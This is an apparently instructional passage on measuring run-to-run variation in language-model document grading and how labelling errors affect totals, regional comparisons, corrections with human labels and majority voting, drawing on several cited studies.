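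In that case the response named the model that had produced it, so software that saved that name would have recorded the switch. A provider can also change its hardware or server software without changing any name the user sees. The agency could look for such changes by sending the same set of reports every week. But if the answers already vary from run to run, a single changed label won't show that the provider has changed anything, so the agency first needs to know how much variation is normal.

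## How much grades change between runs

To measure normal variation, the agency can send the same reports to the model several times without changing anything and compare the labels. Different ways of summarising the same results can give very different impressions.

### Flip rate, share of changed reports and kappa

The flip rate is the probability that two runs on the same report give different labels. To estimate it, the agency pairs up the runs of each report, works out what share of the pairs disagree, and averages over the reports. Five runs make ten pairs. Here is an invented result for 100 reports:

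| Labels over five runs | Reports | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 90 | 0% |
| Four of one, one of the other | 6 | 40% |
| Three of one, two of the other | 4 | 60% |

The flip rate is 0.06 × 40% + 0.04 × 60% = 4.8%. The share of reports that changed label at least once is about twice as high, at 10% (ten of 100).

The share of documents that receive different labels across runs depends on the number of runs. If a model labels a report "yes" 90% of the time, any two runs will differ 18% of the time, regardless of how many runs there are in total. But the chance of seeing both labels at least once is 41% in five runs and 65% in ten. A supplier that tests its product with two runs will therefore report fewer unstable documents than a customer who tests it with ten.

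Kappa between runs compares the flip rate with the disagreement that random labelling would produce. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is. At a flip rate of 4.8%, it is 0.85 if 20% of the labels are "yes" but only 0.49 if 5% are.

Each of these figures leaves out some of the information in the table. In the table, ten reports account for all the changes, so the agency has a short list of doubtful reports to read. The flip rate would also be 4.8% if every report had about a 2.5% chance of getting its less common label, but the agency would then have no such list.

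### What counts as the same request

A flip rate describes a single configuration. If the agency changes the wording between runs, the flip rate also includes the effect of the wording, as happened with the Texas A&M query about feminism and the Stockholm Environment Institute's pilot.

beSpacific's *Not ready for the bench* reproduces the abstract of a study of legal interpretation, which found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to "wildly different conclusions". This is a good reason to test several wordings, but it doesn't measure how often a model gives different answers to the same wording.

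In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) built a testing tool that reports "repeat alpha" for agreement between runs of one model on the same task and "cross-model alpha" for agreement between different models. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure related to kappa that works with any number of runs and allows for missing answers. The tool can represent each model by its most accurate run, but the researchers warn that this can overstate the performance of a model with many runs.

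### Suzuki's test of commercial services

In October 2026, Suzuki sent the 70 prompts about blood glucose meters to seven models, each through two commercial deployments, usually the developer's own interface and a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. The prompts contained between 12,000 and 500,000 characters of documents. Suzuki sent each prompt to all fourteen deployments five times on one day and five times on the next.

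The table shows each deployment's first-day results. In each cell, the first number is for the developer's main interface and the second is for the other route.

| Model | Prompts with a label change, of 70 | Prompts with a change in cited passages | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 0% / 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 3.4% / 0% |
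| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 4.6% / 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 8.1% / 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 9.1% / 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 10.3% / 13.7% |

Ten deployments changed at least one label that day, and two more did so between the first day and the second. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock gave the same labels in all ten runs.

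The table is a poor basis for choosing between models. The 95% intervals are 3.9% to 13.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's interface and 1.4% to 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's, so they overlap considerably. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the intervals were calculated as if all 70 prompts were independent, but the prompts came from only 49 device-requirement pairs. Suzuki also cautions that the results are not a ranking of the models.

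For most deployments, all the label changes occurred on a minority of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label in all five runs on 59 of the 70 prompts. On the other 11, the labels from any given pair of runs differed about half the time. One of those prompts was about whether a manufacturer had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. One run returned "Satisfied" and cited precision studies that used ten meters. Another returned "Not satisfied" and cited interference studies with only two measurements per meter. The remaining three returned "Cannot determine".

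On the first day, the fourteen deployments produced 101 cases in which a prompt's label changed between runs. In 81 of these, at least one run answered "Cannot determine". The other 20 switched between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied". These switches are more serious because a reviewer is likely to recheck a requirement marked "Cannot determine" but might accept a definite verdict. Seven of the 20 came from GPT-6 Astra through Azure.

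### Changes in the evidence

In twelve of the fourteen deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did. Claude Opus 5.5 cited different passages on 23 prompts, including 13 on which its label never changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited different passages on 30 of the 57 prompts where its label never changed. Suzuki counted two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character, so these counts may be too low.

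A second run can give the same label but quote a different passage to support it. This can be harmless. If a programme report describes consultation meetings in March and June, either one supports a "yes". But the second quotation might be weaker, and the agency's staff rely on the quotation to check the label. An agency that compares only the labels would miss this change.

### Routes, days and reasoning

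In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only two through Bedrock, with the same model version and settings. The difference in labels (four prompts versus none) could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125), but the differences in passages and full output are too large for that. Suzuki found no clear difference in labels or passages between access routes for the other six models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two routes in the table isn't good evidence of a real difference, because Suzuki tested them on different days. When 20 short prompts were sent through both routes on the same day, one label changed on each route.

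On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave every prompt the same label in all five runs. Between the two days, however, the label changed for one prompt through one route and for two prompts through the other, which a one-day test would have missed. The chance that two full outputs differed was 1% to 9% within a day and 18% to 52% across days. The model's name stayed the same, and Suzuki could not tell from outside what had changed.

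Cutting reasoning to its minimum made labels less stable, most of all for GPT-6 Luna. The number of prompts on which its label changed rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's interface and from 18 to 43 through Azure. Part of the rise came from 53 of 1,400 requests on which the model reached its output limit without a usable answer, because Suzuki counted each of these as a change. But Gemini 3.6 Flash also went from no changed labels to seven through the Gemini API. Perhaps different lines of reasoning often lead to the same label, even though longer reasoning gives two runs more places to diverge, while a model that answers at once depends more on a single random draw.

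Shorter prompts may reduce label changes slightly. Suzuki also sent each deployment 49 prompts with only six retrieved passages each, and the flip rate through the developers' own interfaces was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small and the sets of prompts differ, so the improvement is uncertain. Retrieval can also miss the relevant passage, which would make a wrong label more stable.

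### What five identical runs can rule out

Zeros in the table don't prove stability. Suppose a model had a 45% chance of departing from its usual label each time it read a certain prompt. Five runs in a row would still give the usual label

0.55⁵ = 5%

of the time. Five identical runs therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a chance of change above 45% for that prompt.

The 70 prompts together are more informative. If none of their labels changes, the upper limit on the share of prompts whose label would change in five runs is 4.2%, or about 6% counting only the 49 distinct pairs. These limits apply to similar prompts on the same day, and Suzuki's second day with Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests they may not hold on other days.

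Repeating the test on another day is affordable. At list prices, the 350 requests for one day cost about $1 for GPT-6 Luna and $100 to $110 for GPT-6 Astra.

### How many documents to repeat

In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models from seven developers read 1,350 financial news articles and predict whether each article would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. Each model read every article five times at temperature 0.

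They chose the number of articles with a formula from research on human raters:

*n* = *z*²*C* / *E*²

Here *E* is the largest acceptable margin of error, which the researchers set at 0.10, and *z* depends on the confidence level. *C* comes from published tables and depends on the measure of agreement, the number of labels and the number of runs. They wanted 90% confidence for up to seven models at once, which required a larger *z* than a test of one model. With five runs, the formula gave 216 articles for one measure, 847 for simple agreement and 1,317 for the most demanding measure. They rounded up the largest number. For a single model, the same formula gives about 600.

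A margin of 0.10 is wide for an agency whose flip rate may be only 8%. To estimate that rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, the agency needs to have the model grade about 700 randomly chosen reports twice. Megahed and colleagues advise choosing difficult and varied examples, with equal numbers of each label. Such a set is good for comparing models, but it may have a higher flip rate than the whole corpus.

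In a study by Megahed and colleagues, most of the 14 models gave the same label in all five runs on 88–98% of articles, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 90–98%. The lowest figure was 76.2%, for a very small version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers counted invalid answers such as "neutral" as disagreements, which partly explains the low consistency of some small models.

Different measures of consistency can give very different figures on the same real data. In one study, GPT-4o changed its label at least once on 7.7% of articles, while its flip rate works out to about 3.5% and its chance-corrected agreement was 0.93. Different models agreed with one another less than each agreed with itself, with chance-corrected agreement between about 0.71 and 0.83 for groups of two to seven models.

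The models are old, and the researchers' labels were simpler than Suzuki's and had no option for missing evidence. Both differences could affect the flip rate, so an agency shouldn't expect either study to predict its own rate.

### Legal questions and the 12,000 tests

Models have been much less consistent on legal questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on 500 hard questions, drawn from real cases, about which side should win. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes picked a different winner when given the same question again.

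In *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), a researcher describes running a larger number of tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models answered multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, applied legal principles to new facts, and did legal research that required citations. The researcher ran each task 1,000 times, with settings meant to keep the output as consistent as possible, and did not count differences in wording alone as inconsistencies.

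The underlying study is probably Or Cohen-Sasson's *Stochastic Justice: Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI* (2025). Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, recommends it on this subject. The article also compares human inconsistency with AI inconsistency, which it calls "stochastic variation", but it does not confirm the link.

| Type of task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
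|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research | below 26% | 21–75% |

These percentages aren't comparable with one minus a flip rate, because an answer counted as consistent only if its reasoning matched as well as its conclusion. The complex tasks also had more and longer parts. If a task has five parts and each is consistent 90% of the time, all five will be consistent only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The article sensibly recommends asking for one thing per prompt. An agency that puts ten questions into one prompt should measure each answer's consistency separately.

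The total of 12,000 equals four models times three types of task times 1,000 runs, so the study may have used very few distinct tasks. A thousand runs measure consistency on one task very precisely but provide little information about other tasks. Megahed and colleagues used many documents with a few runs of each, which is a much more useful design for a corpus of 10,000 different reports.

### One person repeating the work

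People also change their minds, but researchers rarely ask the same person to label the same text twice. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert with three families of models. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and each model family did it ten times.

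The expert placed segment boundaries fairly consistently across runs, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappa for the expert's labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The models' labels had a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85. The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low scores. In two of the myths, the expert's runs often had the same labels in the same order but started each one a step earlier or later.

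This is weak evidence that models are generally more consistent than people. The comparison used a single reader, who had the category names but no written definitions, on a task that Shvets chose because it has no correct answer. The models' runs were also almost simultaneous, so nothing had time to change between them. To compare its staff with a model, an agency could have staff regrade some old reports a few months later, mixed in with their usual work and under the same rubric, and rerun the model after the same interval.

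### 800 changed labels and a steady total

Suppose the agency grades all 10,000 reports twice and the flip rate is 8%. About 800 reports get a different label the second time. The total number of "yes" labels may barely change, because reports that switch from "yes" to "no" can offset those that switch from "no" to "yes".

If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total behaves like the difference between heads and tails in 800 coin tosses. Its typical movement, measured as a standard deviation, is

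√800 = 28

or 0.28% of the corpus. An agency that found 2,000 "yes" labels in the first run would usually find between about 1,945 and 2,055 in the second.

The list of programmes behind that total is much less stable. In a second run, about 400 of the 2,000 "yes" reports would become "no" and about 400 others would become "yes", so about one in five programmes on the first list would be missing from the second.

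When the same configuration is run twice, labels change equally often in each direction on average, because neither run is more likely to answer "yes". Changing the configuration can shift more labels one way than the other. When Suzuki moved the repeatable pipeline to another model of GPU, 21 assessments lost the label "Satisfied" and eight gained it, for a net loss of 13. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the agency's 800 changes split 500 to 300, its total would move by 200.

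### Repetition and correctness

The average error rate across two runs is at least half the flip rate, because if a report has one correct label and the runs give it different labels, at least one of those labels is wrong. For example, if 8% of reports change labels between runs, at least 4% of the labels from the two runs are wrong.

But the flip rate sets no upper limit on the error rate. A model with a flip rate of zero could have any error rate from 0% to 100%, because it can misread the same sentence in the same way every time. In the test by Megahed and colleagues, one version of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same label all five times on 98.4% of articles. When the researchers compared the models' labels with the next day's share price movements, all 14 models were right between about 48% and 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Share prices are very hard to predict from published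 news, so the models may have read the articles well, but their consistency did not indicate whether their predictions would come true.

Suzuki's pipeline had a flip rate of zero on both kinds of GPU, but the two kinds gave different results on 34 assessments, so at least one result was wrong in each case.

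## What errors in single grades do to totals, comparisons and rankings

When 800 of the agency's 10,000 labels changed between runs, the total barely changed, because about as many labels changed in one direction as in the other. Errors like these, which don't favour any label or kind of report, are random, and they partly cancel when the agency adds up its labels. Adding more reports doesn't cancel systematic errors, which favour one label or occur more often in some kinds of report than in others.

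Grading errors cancel out more fully, as a share of the total, when there are more reports. Across all 10,000 reports, a flip rate of 8% typically moves the total by 0.28 percentage points. In an office with 100 reports, about eight labels change, and the total typically moves by about 2.8 reports (√8), or 2.8 percentage points. The same model can therefore give a dependable national figure but a poor one for a single office.

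A model that is equally likely to mislabel any report can still produce a wrong total. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 reports describe consultation and the model gets each label wrong 5% of the time. It misses 100 of the 2,000 and wrongly adds 400 of the other 8,000, so the agency counts 2,300. These errors also shrink differences between groups. If the true rates in two regions are 20% and 30%, the measured rates are 23% and 32%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 9.

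### A gap between two regions that isn't there

Suppose that each of two regions has 5,000 reports, and that 20% of the reports in each describe consultation. The model recognises 90% of these in both regions. But the southern office asks managers for a section on "community engagement", where they mostly describe information sessions, and the model often mistakes these for consultation. Among reports that don't describe consultation, it wrongly labels 15% "yes" in the south, compared with 5% in the north.

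| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that describe consultation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct "yes" labels | 900 | 900 |
| False "yes" labels | 200 | 600 |
| Measured rate | 22% | 30% |

The agency would find a gap of 8 percentage points, and the textbook formula would give a 95% interval of 6.3 to 9.7 points. The formula assumes that every label is right, so the interval looks more reliable than it is. Grading more reports would narrow the interval without correcting the error in the 8-point estimate.

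Correcting the figures with an average error rate would make the comparison worse. The model's false positive rate across both regions is 10%. With that rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 20% for the whole corpus, but it gives 15% for the north and 25% for the south, which widens the gap to 10 points. With each region's own false positive rate, the formula gives 20% for both.

The agency therefore needs to measure errors separately for any groups it wants to compare. Its 200 reference labels would include, from each region, about 80 reports without consultation, with perhaps four false "yes" labels in the north and 12 in the south. That is barely enough to distinguish a real difference in error rates from chance. Error rates can also differ between years, and distort the comparison, if the agency changes its report template.

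### When a more accurate annotator gives a worse answer

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 hospital records to see how labelling errors change an estimated effect. In the simulation, a new antibiotic makes the odds of an adverse reaction about 2.7 times as high, which corresponds to a regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators label the records for reactions:

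| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of those in the comparison group | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of those in the comparison group | 94% | 1.43 |

The random errors pull the estimate towards zero. The other two annotators make fewer than half as many errors, but their estimates are further from the truth, one too high and the other too low.

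Yang and Wang then used eight models to relabel the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a literacy programme in 30 US schools, where trained graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on pupils' argumentative writing about social studies. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave a fairly small effect, while one with a correlation of 0.65 came closest to the original result.

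The second study was about Russian state television. In the crowdworkers' labels, broadcasters credited Russian officials with good economic news more often than they linked officials to bad news. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The crowdworkers may also have made mistakes, but the models contradicted one another, so they can't all have been right. Rerunning the models would probably not have exposed the problem, because Yang and Wang had used greedy decoding and settings meant to make the output repeatable.

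Even leading models can disagree enough to change a study's conclusions. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores*, three frontier models used the same rubric to rate how exposed occupations are to AI, and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimated effect of AI on county labour markets was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and not significant with another's.

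### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this risk across 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting humour to classifying sentences in party manifestos, and all had reference labels. The researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, using five to seven prompts per task.

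They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is significantly more common in one group of texts than in another, as in the comparison between the agency's two regions. One example is whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A difference is significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05). A conclusion was wrong if the model's labels showed a difference where the reference labels showed none, missed a difference, or reversed its direction.

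| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels chosen at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the reference labels show no difference and one for those where they do. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about a third of cases. Labels from the smallest models did so in half, hardly better than random labels. The paper's final list of recommendations gives 27% for large models and 47% for small ones. When GPT-4o's labels did lead to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

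High accuracy made wrong conclusions less likely but did not rule them out. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was greatest for borderline results, where the reference labels gave a *p* close to 0.05. In those cases, the rate of false differences rose to nearly 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the reference labels give *p* = 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the two estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues checked for this and found that their risk estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the reference results. The models are also old now, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

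Newer models can still get a comparison badly wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had several models, including GPT-5.5, label legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil. Republicans' tweets were less often uncivil according to the human labels but more often uncivil according to all ten combinations of model and prompt, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the ten. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels, came close to the human result.

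On two other datasets, one of articles about political threats and one of campaign advertisements, the best models came close to the human result without any correction. But a researcher without a full set of human labels couldn't have known which datasets needed correction.

### Choosing the answer in advance

A dishonest researcher could also exploit these differences. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there are at least 90 versions of each analysis. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one version produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. Where the labels did show a difference, at least one version hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

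These figures owe a lot to the number of attempts. If each of 90 versions had an independent 5% chance of showing a false difference, which is the rate that a significance test is designed to allow, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ = 99%

The 94.4% therefore shows how easily someone could cheat, while the table is better evidence of how often an honest analyst would go wrong. Baumann and colleagues recommend the usual defence against selective reporting, which is for researchers to register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

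### How one run can change a conclusion

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary run-to-run variation adds to these problems. In financial research, measures from a single run can make regression coefficients unstable and chance patterns look significant. But Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility*, ran simulations for finance and accounting tasks and found that statistical conclusions were "remarkably robust" to this variation.

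Whether grading the documents again changes a result's statistical significance depends on how close the result is to the threshold. Roughly, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If an estimate averages 2.1 standard errors and a new grading run typically moves it by 0.3, it will fall below the threshold in about a third of runs. If it averages 4 standard errors, it will almost never do so. An analyst can't tell from a single run how far the next one would move the estimate.

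### Correcting an average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which can correct a judge model's flag rate, can also correct the grader's own labels with human labels for a random subset of reports. Its simplest version estimates an average as

estimate = average model label in the corpus + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) notes that statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

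In the example with two regions, the model labels 2,600 of the 10,000 reports "yes", or 26%. Suppose staff label 200 randomly chosen reports and find 40 that describe consultation, while the model had labelled 52 of the same 200 "yes". The average difference is −12/200, or −6 percentage points, so the estimate is

26% − 6% = 20%

If the model made 16 false "yes" labels and four false "no" labels in the sample, the 95% interval runs from 15.7% to 24.3%. The staff's 200 labels alone would give a wider interval, from 14.5% to 25.5%. Adding the model's labels narrows the interval about as much as adding 130 human labels would.

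A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the model made equal numbers of errors in both directions and was wrong on more than 16% of reports, the agency would get a narrower interval by ignoring it. PPI++, the tuned version, therefore gives the model's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (average model label in the corpus) + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

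*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026) explains that a weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. In the agency's example, the best weight is about 0.67, which narrows the interval to between 16.2% and 23.8%.

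As with the site visits, this corrects the total but not the individual labels. About 1,000 of the model's labels are wrong, and the staff have identified only the 20 errors in their sample.

The agency can apply the same formula to each region. If 100 of the 200 checked reports come from each region, the correction is typically about −2 points in the north and −10 in the south, bringing both estimates to 20%. The margin of error for the gap between them is plus or minus 8.5 points. The agency can no longer claim that the south consults more, but it also can't rule out a real gap as large as the original 8 points. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many human labels.

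### Correcting a regression

An agency may want to relate consultation to several variables at once, such as region, budget and year. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which applies a similar correction to regressions. In one of the paper's simulations, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

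The method starts with a random sample of documents for experts to label. The analyst then trains a simple statistical model to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other facts about the document, using separate documents for training and prediction. Each document in the corpus gets a corrected value:

- if no expert has labelled it, the prediction
- if an expert has labelled it, prediction + (expert label − prediction) / π

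Here π is the probability that the document is sampled. The analyst uses these values in the regression instead of the language model's labels.

Suppose the agency samples 200 of its 10,000 reports, so π is 0.02, and the prediction for a certain kind of report is 0.1. An unchecked report keeps the value 0.1. A checked report gets 0.1 + 0.9/0.02 = 45.1 if the expert label is "yes" and 0.1 − 0.1/0.02 = −4.9 if it is "no". These values make no sense as grades for individual reports, but they work on average because each checked report stands for 50 in the corpus. If 10% of the checked reports are "yes", their values average exactly 0.1.

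As with weighted samples of production output, every document needs a known, nonzero probability of being selected for labelling. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that labelling only the most recent or the easiest documents breaks the correction. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) similarly argue in *Large Language Models* that valid estimates in economics require a validation sample alongside the model's output.

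### What the corrections cost

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts without a correction raised the rate to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections lowered it, in one case to the intended 5%, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used a model, with an overall risk of about 20%.

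Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a similar drawback on the legislators' tweets. Design-based supervised learning brought every model's estimate close to the human result, even for a model that mislabelled 48% of the tweets. But when humans labelled 10% of the tweets, the interval from their labels alone was 0.25 wide, compared with 0.30 after correcting the best model's labels and 0.46 after correcting the worst model's. Combining three open-weight models brought the width back to about 0.25, so on this task the models added almost nothing to the human labels.

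The agency's example is more favourable because its model is correct about 90% of the time and the sample is large enough to show it. An agency can compare the two intervals on its own data before deciding whether to include the model's labels.

These corrections also keep any consistent mistake in the human labels, such as counting local officials as affected people. For texts that careful people read differently, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single estimate. They use disagreement among models to judge how many such texts remain, so they need not assume that every text has one right label.

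### Cut-offs and ranks

Tiers and rankings can turn small changes in a score into large changes in how an institution treats a document. The Stockholm Environment Institute's five tiers have boundaries at 25, 50, 75 and 90 points. Suppose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a new run raised half of them by two points and lowered the other half by two. About 8% of documents, or roughly 170 of the 2,164, would change tier. The number in each tier would stay about the same, because as many documents would rise across each boundary as fall.

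With a systematic shift, such as a new model giving every document two extra points, the same 8% would change tier, but all of them would move up. Someone who compared the tiers before and after the change might conclude that policies had improved.

Rankings are even more sensitive when scores are close. Suppose the agency has 100 offices with 100 reports each, and ranks them by the share of reports that the model labels "yes". If the shares are spread evenly between 10% and 30%, neighbouring offices are 0.2 percentage points apart. The typical run-to-run change of 2.8 points would move one office past about 14 others if their shares stayed the same. If an office adopted the southern template and its measured rate rose by 8 points, it could climb 40 places even if it had not consulted any additional people.

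A cut-off can also turn a false gap between regions into a difference in funding. If the agency withheld funds from any region below 25%, the north, at 22%, would lose its funds and the south, at 30%, would keep them. With correct labels, both regions would be at 20% and both would lose their funds.

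## Repeating runs: voting, flagging and abstaining

When a single label can decide whether a programme keeps its funds, the agency may not want to rely on one run. It can have the model label each report several times and take the most common label, a method called majority voting. It can also flag doubtful reports for a person to read when the runs disagree.

### How voting changes accuracy

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.8 of labelling a certain report correctly on each run. The majority of five runs is correct if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

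10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%

If the probability of a correct label on each run is 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%, so voting makes the result worse. In both cases, voting makes the model's usual label even more likely.

These probabilities are for a single report, so using the model's overall accuracy in the formula is a mistake. Voting would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 94% if it had an 80% chance of being right on each report, but would change nothing if it were always right on 80% of reports and always wrong on the rest.

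The agency's model is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 7,500 of its 10,000 reports get the same label on every run, and that 400 of those labels are wrong. The other 2,500 get their usual label 80% of the time, and that label is right for 2,000 of them and wrong for 500. These invented numbers give a flip rate of 8% and an accuracy of 88%, with 1,200 wrong labels in a typical run. With five runs and a majority vote, the results would be about:

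| Votes for the winning label | Reports | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 8,320 | 564 | 7% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,040 | 218 | 21% |
| 3 of 5 | 640 | 205 | 32% |
| Total | 10,000 | 987 | 10% |

Voting raises accuracy from 88% to 90%, and even an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 91%. Split votes are more useful as a warning, because close votes are wrong more than four times as often as unanimous ones. But over half of the errors that remain after voting occur on unanimous votes.

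Voting works for labels but not for reasons and quotations, so the agency should keep the reasons and quotations from one of the runs that gave the winning label. Voting also has no effect if the server returns identical output every time.

### Why agreement overstates confidence

If each run were 88% accurate and the runs made independent errors, only about one unanimous label in 21,000 would be wrong. In the table, about one in 15 is wrong. The runs share errors because they use the same model, rubric and text.

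On hard questions, agreement between runs can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected by asking models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, with 36% wrong. Some of the agreement arose because the models tended to choose options in certain positions in the list. The agency can guard against this by changing the order of its labels between runs.

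These models are old, and deciding whether a report describes a meeting should be easier than answering graduate science questions. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model and test that Ding examined, but the correlation was weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem on trivia questions. In three further runs, one model repeated the same four of its nine errors every time, and another repeated the same two of its eight.

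Giving more weight to the runs in which a model seems more confident doesn't appear to help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven such methods with eight models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) had six models sort 428 software bug reports into intrinsic bugs (faults in the project's own code), extrinsic bugs (faults caused by something outside it) and reports that weren't bugs. They ran each combination of model and prompt three times and took the majority label. All three runs agreed on 89.5% of reports on average, and at least two agreed on 99.7%.

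The best accuracy after voting was 81.5%. Redesigning the process to determine first whether a report described a bug, and only then where the bug came from, raised this by 1.2 percentage points to 82.7%. Gupta and colleagues don't report a separate gain from voting, but it was probably small because the runs were so similar.

Extrinsic bugs were the least stable category and the one the models most often got wrong. All three runs agreed on 80% of them, but 51% of the chosen labels were wrong. So on average at least 31% of extrinsic bugs must have received the same wrong label in all three runs, and a rule that flags only split votes would have missed them.

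### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

A split vote may mean that the report is ambiguous or the rubric is vague. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by running seven open-weight models ten times on their 1,400 political science texts, at a temperature of 1. They then compared the texts on which their three human coders had agreed with those on which they had disagreed.

| Model | Label changed, coders agreed | Label changed, coders split |
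|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The difference is statistically significant for the first three models but not for the other four. Even a significant difference may be of little practical use. Qwen2.5 14B changed its label six times as often on the texts that divided people, but it still gave the same label in all ten runs on 94% of them. An agency therefore has to test whether its own model's label changes indicate ambiguous reports.

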